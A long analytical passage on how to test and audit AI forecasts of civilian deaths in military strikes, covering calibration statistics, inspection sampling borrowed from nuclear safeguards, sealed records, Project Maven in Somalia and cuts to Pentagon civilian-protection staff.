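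Without a reliable record of which strikes used AI, an evaluator can't calculate an observed-to-expected ratio for the AI system, and comparisons with other strikes become misleading. Suppose that in a hypothetical campaign, 8% of 500 AI-assisted strikes killed civilians, compared with 4% of 500 others. If 30% of the strikes in each group are mislabeled, the apparent rates are 6.8% and 5.2%, so a doubling of the risk looks like an increase of less than a third. If half are mislabeled, both rates appear to be 6%.

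The same gap makes it harder to determine what went wrong at the Minab school. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and others who blamed the people who compiled the target list, whereas the Los Angeles Times' sources also blamed over-reliance on Maven. A log of what the software displayed about the school, and when, would help show how much it contributed.

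Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to require traceability in all such systems. The record needs to name each model and the figure or decision it affected. A box marked "AI used" would add little, because a force that uses AI routinely would tick it for nearly every strike.

### Rewards that favour the wrong forecast

A force might pay a contractor according to the model's Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. If the outcomes come from the attacker's own reports, the best-paid forecast is the one that predicts the reports. Let q be the forecast and r the probability that the record will show harm. The expected score is

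r(1 − r) + (q − r)²

which is lowest when q equals r. In the version of the invented case with 200 harmful strikes, the true risk is 20% but r is only 4%:

| Forecast | Expected score against the reports | Expected score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, the true risk | 0.064 | 0.160 |
| 4%, the reported rate | 0.038 | 0.186 |

Lower scores are better, so the contractor earns more by forecasting 4%. Another scoring formula would not help, because any formula that rewards accurate probabilities judges accuracy against the recorded outcomes.

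The incentive is worse if the same office makes the forecast and writes the report. It can forecast zero every time, record no deaths, and get a perfect score. Sealing the forecasts doesn't prevent this, and may increase the temptation to change the reports, since they are the only thing left to adjust. After a sealed forecast of 1%, recording a death adds 0.98 to the total squared error, while recording none adds 0.0001. For forecasts above 50%, the office scores better by recording a death.

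The outcomes used for payment therefore have to come from someone other than the attacker. Suppose inspectors investigate a random 10% of strikes and the attacker's reports fill in the rest. In the example above, the recorded harm rate would be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4%, or 5.6%, so the best-paid forecast would still be far too low. If the force pays only on the inspected strikes, the best-paid forecast is 20%. This assumes that inspectors detect the harm in every harmful strike they investigate. If they detect it in only 80% of those strikes, the best-paid forecast drops to 16%.

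### Comparing declarations with inspectors' measurements

Nuclear inspectors work with records written by the party they inspect. Operators of nuclear plants declare how much material they hold and move, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody has diverted it to weapons. The agency has 60 years of experience with field inspections, according to its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022). In 2021 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations (World Nuclear News, *IAEA says in-field verification back above pre-pandemic levels*).

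Inspectors measure a sample of items themselves and compare each result with the operator's figure. If a difference exceeds a set threshold, they investigate the cause, as *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* explains. An operator could evade that test by falsifying many items by small amounts, so inspectors can also add up the differences over the whole sample.

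The same two tests would work for deaths. In an invented example, inspectors visit the sites of 40 out of 1,000 strikes. The attacker declared 40 deaths at those sites and the inspectors count 60, but no single site differs by more than two deaths. A test that flags only sites with a difference of three or more would flag none of them. If honest counting errors were independent and had a standard deviation of one death per strike, the total would have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. The shortfall of 20 is more than three times that, so the attacker's figures are almost certainly biased. Scaled up to all 1,000 strikes, the shortfall would be about 500 deaths, with a 95% interval of roughly 190 to 810.

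Access for inspectors is harder to arrange in war. A plant operator holds both the records and the uranium, so one agreement can give inspectors access to both. An attacker holds the strike files, but its enemy may control the ground where the bombs fell, and in that case inspectors need permission from both sides.

### How many records to check

The IAEA aims to detect falsified records with a specified probability when it designs its sampling plans (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017, *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*). It wants to find at least one defective item if the defective items add up to a "significant quantity" of nuclear material (Krieger and Burr, *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*). For strikes, someone would have to decide how many false records are enough to matter.

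If a share f of a large set of records is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 5% false, each check has a 95% chance of picking a true record. The chance that 59 checks all do so is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, which leaves a 95.2% chance of finding at least one false record. With 58 checks the chance is just under 95%. Inspectors need more checks if falsehoods are rarer or if they sometimes fail to recognise one:

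| Share of records that are false | Checks needed if inspectors recognise every false record | Checks needed if they recognise 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the whole set. If 5% of the records are false, 57 checks are enough for a set of 1,000 records and 59 are enough for a set of a million.

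Random checks can show that false reports are rarer than some level, but they can never prove that there are none. NAPPO, a plant-protection organisation, gives inspectors the same warning about sampling for pests. In the invented case of 1,000 strikes, the attacker recorded 960 as harmless. If inspectors checked 59 of those at random and confirmed them all, about 46 of the 960 could still have killed civilians, more than the 40 harmful strikes the model predicted in total. A sample of 59 is likely to catch widespread false reporting but is too small to establish that a model is well calibrated.

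The draw has to come after the force has sealed its reports. If the force knows beforehand which 59 strikes inspectors will visit, it can report those honestly and falsify the rest. The force also shouldn't make the draw alone, since it could repeat the draw until it liked the result. The two sides can each seal a random number, then open both and use the sum to choose the strikes. Neither side can then bias the choice, as long as refusing to open a number counts as a violation.

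### Making a false report cost more than it gains

Inspection deters a false report if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false report

If inspectors check 59 of 1,000 strikes at random, they have a 5.9% chance of catching a single false report, so the penalty has to be at least 17 times the gain from filing it to deter it. If they recognise only 80% of the false reports they check, the penalty has to be 21 times the gain.

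Auditing every strike once one report is proven false can greatly reduce the penalty needed. If a force files 50 false reports among 1,000, the 59 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the full audit then exposes all 50, a penalty for each false report slightly larger than the gain from it is enough. The rule adds little deterrence for a force with only one false report, because the chance of detecting it is still 5.9%.

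That single report may matter most, because a government could gain more from concealing a strike that killed a hundred people than it would lose from any penalty its parliament or allies would impose, such as suspending the model or withholding intelligence. Inspectors should therefore investigate every credible allegation of mass casualties as well as the random sample, and keep the two sets separate in the statistics.

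An honest mistake should not carry the same penalty as a lie. An attacker that wrongly reported no deaths may have been honest if its video showed only a collapsed roof, but the report is much harder to excuse if the sealed file contains footage of bodies.

### Auditing secret files

A strike file may reveal how a force finds its targets or who informs for it. States are cautious even with less revealing information. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) reports that most are reluctant to declare how many nuclear warheads they have.

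Delaying inspection removes some of the danger. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) describes a later version of the glass-box scheme in which the state keeps its records and a treaty organisation holds the hashes. The organisation would request the records of attacks chosen at random or because of a specific doubt, after a delay of months but probably not much more than a year. Without a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes. A year may be too long for testing forecasts if the force has replaced the model by then.

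The force can also open a file in stages. Philippe and colleagues nest one sealed message inside another, so that a state can reveal a site's location first and its contents later. A strike file could put the forecast and time of attack in the outer layer, the imagery in the next, and the intelligence source in the innermost. A sudden rise in the number of hashes could warn of an offensive even if none are opened. Sending one hash for a whole batch of files would hide how many files there are.

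Some checks require a person to read the complete files. Auditors with security clearance could do this on military premises and publish only totals, much as Florida's specialists inspect secret hurricane models. They would need a written right of access, like a reinsurer's, and protection from losing their clearance over an unwelcome finding. They could discover from a file that a planner had ignored a report of twelve occupants, but not how many people died if nobody had counted.

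A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical procedure that lets one party prove some claims about hidden data while revealing nothing except that the claims are true. Without opening the file, a force could in principle prove that its 1,000 sealed forecasts add up to 40, or that it calculated a Brier score correctly from sealed forecasts and reports. Proving that a forecast came from the sealed version of a large model could require a great deal of computing.

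A zero-knowledge proof covers only data that someone has sealed. It can show that the model turned an input of 4 occupants into a forecast of 2 deaths, but not that there were 4 people in the house. A Brier score calculated correctly from false reports is still misleading, and a strike that nobody entered isn't covered at all. The proof can therefore reduce how much an auditor needs to read, but somebody still has to visit the site to check what happened.

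### Measures in use and measures only proposed

The parts of this system are at very different stages:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Random checks of an operator's declarations | In use at nuclear facilities |
| Hash functions | In widespread use in ordinary software |
| Recordings of remotely controlled attacks | Routine in armed forces, according to Altmann, but without an outside seal |
| Labels on AI-generated intelligence | In use at one US agency, according to Airwars |
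| Forensic study of recovered drones | In use to trace components; proposed as a test for autonomous attacks |
| Glass boxes on consoles and weapons | Proposed in 2013; still in need of development and testing in 2024 |
| Sealed declarations of nuclear sites | Proposed for North Korea |

Neither the glass-box scheme nor the North Korean one was designed for casualty forecasts, so using them to seal such forecasts would be a new application. Altmann expects the extra equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons, but says researchers still need to study systematically how a state might cheat.

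He considers political will the main obstacle, and the history of arms control supports him. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysed 128 arms-control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. A force that wanted to start without a treaty could deposit sealed forecasts with its own parliament's auditors, who would at least have the original numbers when evidence of deaths arrived.

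## Deciding what use the evidence supports

A developer could truthfully call a model "validated" after checking only its arithmetic, and a commander could take that to mean its forecasts of deaths are accurate. Assessors can prevent this misunderstanding by grading each kind of evidence separately and writing down what each grade allows a user to claim.

### Five grades of evidence

| Evidence | What a user may claim | What can still be wrong |
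|---|---|---|
| The software computes what its specification describes | The number follows from the inputs by the stated method | The method and the inputs |
| Its physical components match weapons tests | The damage forecast is about right for a known weapon and a known building | The number of people inside, and any explosives stored there |
| Its occupancy estimates match independent counts | The number of people is about right for buildings like those counted | Each person's chance of dying |
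| Its output matches the attacker's reports | The software predicts what the attacker will record | Every death the attacker missed |
| Its output matches an independent random sample | The forecasts were right on average for strikes like those sampled | Particular groups of strikes, new places and later versions |

The grades aren't cumulative. For example, a model whose errors offset each other could match a random sample and still have bad occupancy estimates. If an outside study has shown that the attacker misses most of the harm, a match with the attacker's reports can even count against a model.

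At the start of a war, a force has no outcomes to sample, so it may have only the first three kinds of evidence. It can then say that the parts of the model work under the conditions tested, but not how often its strikes will kill civilians. Each grade also needs to specify a model version, a date, a region and a list of weapons. For example, a model tested only on guided bombs dropped on detached houses has no grade for artillery fire near a market.

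### Repairing the invented model

In the invented case of 1,000 strikes, the model forecast 40 harmful ones, which matched the attacker's reports. The model fails because the random follow-up put the true number at about 200, an observed-to-expected ratio of 5.

The obvious repair is to raise the forecasts. If the model had given every strike a 4% risk, moving them all to 20% would take a shift on the logit scale of

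ln(0.20 / 0.80) − ln(0.04 / 0.96) ≈ 1.79

which multiplies the odds by 6. But suppose the invented forecasts vary, with 800 strikes at 1%, 150 at 8% and 50 at 40%. Adding 1.79 to each logit would then raise the predicted total only to about 137, because a forecast of 40% can't rise fivefold. Reaching 200 takes a shift of about 2.42.

Suppose also that a larger follow-up shows how the 200 harmful strikes divide among the three levels:

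| Original forecast | Strikes | Harmful strikes predicted | Predicted after the shift | Harmful strikes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 82 | 120 |
| 8% | 150 | 12 | 74 | 50 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 44 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 200 | 200 |

The total is now right, but the forecasts are still too low for the strikes that looked safest and too high for the others. Re-estimating the calibration slope (about 0.5) would fix most of that, but not an error that depends on something other than the forecast. If 100 of the 800 low-forecast strikes hit a district full of refugees, and those 100 included 60 of the group's 120 harmful strikes, the true risk there would be 60%, against about 9% for the other 700, but the recalibrated model would forecast about 15% for all of them.

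Neither repair changes the ranking. The AUC is 0.63 before and after, so the model remains poor at telling dangerous strikes from safe ones.

The recalibrated model also needs testing on new strikes, because the evaluators chose the shift to match the total for the old strikes. The original follow-up estimated that between 140 and 285 strikes were harmful, so a corrected forecast of 200 could still be off by 30% or 40%. At a harm rate of 20%, a random sample of 100 new sites would establish the new ratio to within a factor of about 1.5, and it would take about 460 sites to get within 20%. Commanders may also refuse more strikes once the forecasts rise, in which case the new strikes will differ from those used to recalibrate the model.

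### When to recalibrate, restrict or withdraw

The force should set its limits before the outcomes arrive, or it will be tempted to accept whatever ratio it gets. The limits need not be symmetrical. A forecast that is too low can cost civilians their lives, while one that is too high can cost a missed target or leave troops under fire for longer. How to trade these against each other is a policy choice that statistics can't make. With limits in place, the decision might follow rules like these:

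| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The ranking is useful and the error is similar across groups | Recalibrate, then test on new strikes before using the forecasts |
| The error is confined to a kind of strike that planners can recognise in advance | Restrict the model to the other kinds |
| The ranking is little better than chance, or nobody can find where the errors lie | Withdraw |
| The force has altered forecasts, lost them or cannot produce the inputs | Withdraw until the record is reliable |

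The hypothetical force should withdraw its model from strike approvals now and try to repair it outside operations. Restricting the model's use would be enough if the refugee district were the only problem and planners could recognise such districts before a strike, rather than only after the deaths are counted.

Withdrawing the model might also make estimates worse, because planners would go back to the standard human method, and nobody has published how accurate that is. A force can find out by still running the withdrawn model without showing planners its forecasts, as hospitals do with sepsis scores, and comparing the sealed forecasts with the human estimates for the same strikes.

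Sometimes the evidence is too thin for any of these rules. In an earlier version of the invented case, the attacker confirmed 25 harmful strikes and a health ministry's list covered 306. With 40 predicted, the ratio of actual to predicted harmful strikes could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 7.7. Wide bounds still allow a decision when both ends would lead to the same action. Suppose the force requires a general's approval for any strike with more than a 10% chance of killing a civilian. If the same ratio applied to every strike, a forecast of 1% would mean a true risk below 8%, so the strike would not need approval. A forecast of 40% would mean a risk of at least 25%, so it would. A forecast of 8% could mean a risk anywhere from 5% to about 60%, so that strike would also have to go to the general.

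That reasoning depends on the ratio being the same everywhere, which the reports can't show. If all 306 harmful strikes were among the 800 with a forecast of 1%, the true risk in that group would be 38%. Until investigators have sampled the low-forecast strikes, a sensible rule is to let the model add precautions but never remove them. A high forecast could lead to review by a general or another hour of surveillance, but a low one would not justify skipping the usual checks. Although another hour of surveillance may be dangerous for soldiers under fire, the rule prevents people from taking less care because of an untested forecast.

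### Maven in Somalia and the limits of campaign totals

A change in the number of civilians killed in a campaign can't replace these tests. Totals depend on how many strikes a force carries out, where, and under what rules, and they include no forecasts to compare with the deaths. Shabibi's November 2026 analysis of Project Maven in Somalia illustrates this problem, even though its data come from outside the military.

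After Maven arrived in December 2017, Airwars' two-year count of alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and its minimum count of civilian deaths rose by 54. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the additional strikes would account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 or so correspond to an increase in deaths per strike.

The published shares of strikes that killed or injured civilians imply roughly 9 such strikes before and a little over 30 after. The share rose by about 7 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +18, so chance alone could explain the rise.

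There are several other explanations:

- **Looser rules.** Strikes had required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed, until President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, The Intercept (2020) reported.
- **Lower-level approval and contractors.** Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article, adds that officers further down the chain of command could now sign off strikes, and that the military made more use of private contractors.
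- **More active Somali forces.** US Africa Command attributed the rise in strikes to local partners who had become more capable and were gathering more information from raids, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019).
- **Changes in recording.** Airwars took over the Somalia records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in spring 2019, and its nine-month review found much more locally reported harm than earlier counts had. If local reporting was better for recent strikes than for old ones, the later period would look worse.

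The timing does not clearly favour Maven as the cause. Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and already 28 early in 2019, so the sharpest rise came more than a year after the software arrived. Maven may have taken time to become useful, but the timing is also consistent with Africa Command's explanation.

Maven could still have contributed by finding more targets or identifying them badly. According to Bot Mutiny's account of Katrina Manson's book on the project, the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on footage from there.

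Shabibi is right that the data provide no evidence that AI reduced harm, but looser rules might have hidden a reduction. For the same reason, the data can't support Palantir's reply that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. To separate the effect of the AI from that of the rules, a researcher would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes made without it under the same rules. Even that comparison would measure the effect of detection software, not the accuracy of a collateral-damage estimate.

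Official counts would be an even worse basis for such a study. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that it grades "Fair" or that US forces confirmed, but US forces had confirmed only five deaths.

### Whether large wars leave room for testing

David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he embraces software that checks for civilians near a target. But he thinks it would help little in a war with China, where planners might face tens of thousands of targets a day. Many would be infrastructure or commanders in deep bunkers, for which he said "collateral damage is not an issue". If planners have no time to check the targets, testing the forecasts afterwards seems even less realistic.

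A Pentagon official replied in the same article that relying on speed puts civilians at much higher risk, and that Chinese jamming could divert weapons from military targets onto civilians. A forecast for the area around a bunker would not include people killed by a missile that landed ten kilometres away. This is another reason to count deaths at any distance, as in the invented case.

The number of visits needed also depends little on the number of strikes. The 460 random visits that would establish the ratio to within 20% in the invented case would do about as well for a campaign of 100,000 strikes with the same harm rate. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel together carried out about 17,000 strikes on Iran, and 460 sites would be under 3% of them.

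Deptula's argument is much stronger on access. American investigators could not visit Chinese cities during a war, and might never be able to. The force would have to rely on weapons tests, aerial occupancy checks, and outcomes from smaller wars with different buildings and weapons. That makes it more important to complete those tests in peacetime and to claim no more than they show.

### Whether numbers displace legal judgement

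Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that AI decision-support systems encourage commanders to treat proportionality as a calculation, when the legal test is what a reasonable commander would conclude from the whole situation. More accurate estimates would not resolve this objection. She sees the software as a continuation of the casualty cut-off values that the US military once used, which also turned a judgement into a number.

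Dorsey describes three ways this could happen. Automation bias means that people trust a machine's recommendation too much. With anchoring, a commander's later judgement stays too close to an early casualty estimate, even if new information supports a different one. Deskilling means that commanders who habitually follow the software lose the ability to judge for themselves.

Anchoring is particularly worrying when the model is badly calibrated. A commander in the invented case who sees 4% and cautiously doubles it will still expect a risk of only 8%, when the true average is 20%. Showing the known error beside the forecast might help. Asking commanders to write down their own estimate before they see the forecast might also help, but it takes time.

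The usual reply is that commanders have to form some expectation of harm anyway, and nobody can test one they don't record. This is a good argument for recording a number, but it doesn't fully answer Dorsey. People will probably defer more to a model that has passed every test than to one known to be unreliable, so validation could make automation bias worse. Dorsey goes too far, though, in writing that deterministic data processing leaves no room for uncertainty. Software can express uncertainty as a probability, and more of it as a range of probabilities, but it can't represent a fact that nobody entered.

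Even a perfectly calibrated forecast would not show whether the harm is excessive. The same predicted harm might be excessive in a strike on a nearly empty warehouse but not in a strike on a rocket launcher about to fire on a town.

Calibration also describes groups of strikes, while a commander decides on one. A commander who has just watched a child walk into the building knows this strike is more dangerous than the typical one with the same forecast. If the commander could wait an hour for the child to leave and still strike the target, the duty to take feasible precautions may require waiting, however small the expected harm.

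### Whether better estimates reduce harm

Dorsey cites work by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski as an example of the view that AI can help protect civilians. Lewis argued for testing the human method because accurate estimates would save lives and also free commanders to act. But these two benefits have opposite effects on the number of deaths.

More accurate forecasts can lower the share of strikes that kill civilians while raising the number that do. Suppose a force refuses any strike with a forecast risk of civilian deaths above 10%. Its old model forecasts 5% for 100 proposals whose true risk is 30%, and 15% for 300 proposals whose true risk is 5%. The force carries out the first group and refuses the second, so 30 strikes kill civilians. With accurate forecasts, it would carry out only the second group, and 15 strikes would kill civilians. If the second group had 900 proposals instead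 of 300, accurate forecasts would raise the number from 30 to 45. In both cases, the share of strikes that kill civilians would fall from 30% to 5%.

Lewis could reasonably answer that the additional strikes might shorten the war or replace more dangerous attacks, but a calibration study wouldn't show whether they would.

Better information also helps only if the people deciding have another option. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about flying F-16s over an Afghan town in 2010 while fighters there fired on an American convoy. He and his wingman held back because they judged that their bombs would destroy nearby buildings. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. No software took part in that decision, but it shows how an expectation of harm can change an attack. If the convoy had been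 losing soldiers and no gunship had been nearby, the pilots might have dropped their bombs despite expecting the same damage.

### Who has the duty and the staff

The United States still has legal duties to protect civilians but has dismissed most of the people who carried them out. The Pentagon's 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan set out more than 100 actions over four years, according to Just Security. It called for civilian-harm teams at the combatant commands and for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The work included assessing harm after strikes and analysing where civilians were likely to be, two of the skills a validation study needs.

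In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut the programme to a third of its staff, shrink it to one small office or abolish it. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that none supported the cuts and that Central Command asked to keep all 16 of its people. Hegseth made deep cuts anyway. Fadel and Bowman put the total staff at about two dozen, down from more than 150. The centre itself had 40 people before the cuts, according to The Intercept (2026).

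According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) found that the department had made progress until 2025 but had since effectively been shutting down parts of the plan. The department had also stopped funding a database of civilian harm that staff could have used to verify reports. On the day the findings came out, the top US commander for the war with Iran said that the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). A former head of harm assessments at the centre thought that even the evaluation understated the damage.

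The department asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal legal requirements behind the programme. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leadership that defunding the work broke the law. By the end of August 2026, Hegseth had not signed a proposal to restore the staff to about 70. A staff that size could run a random follow-up if given the forecasts and the strike log, but two dozen people who also had to review new allegations from Iran probably could not.

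Other parts of the system cover only some of the grades. The Pentagon's weapons testers can check the software and the physics, but they measure blast and debris rather than who was at home. The Dutch commission on Hawija showed that a government can let outsiders examine a strike, but it took more than four years to examine one case, and a validation study might need a hundred cases. The Dutch government also launched the commission on military AI for which Dorsey wrote her paper, but the series that includes her paper offers policy recommendations, not tests of particular models. In September 2026 a multinational group met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in combat. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States had co-founded the effort but sent no delegation. Such meetings could produce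 a common standard for outcome records, but member states would still have to hire people to compile the records.

*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up the work of its remaining civilian-protection staff. If staff use such a tool to judge which reports of harm are credible, its mistakes will enter the outcome record that evaluators use to test the forecasts, so evaluators will have to test the assistant too.
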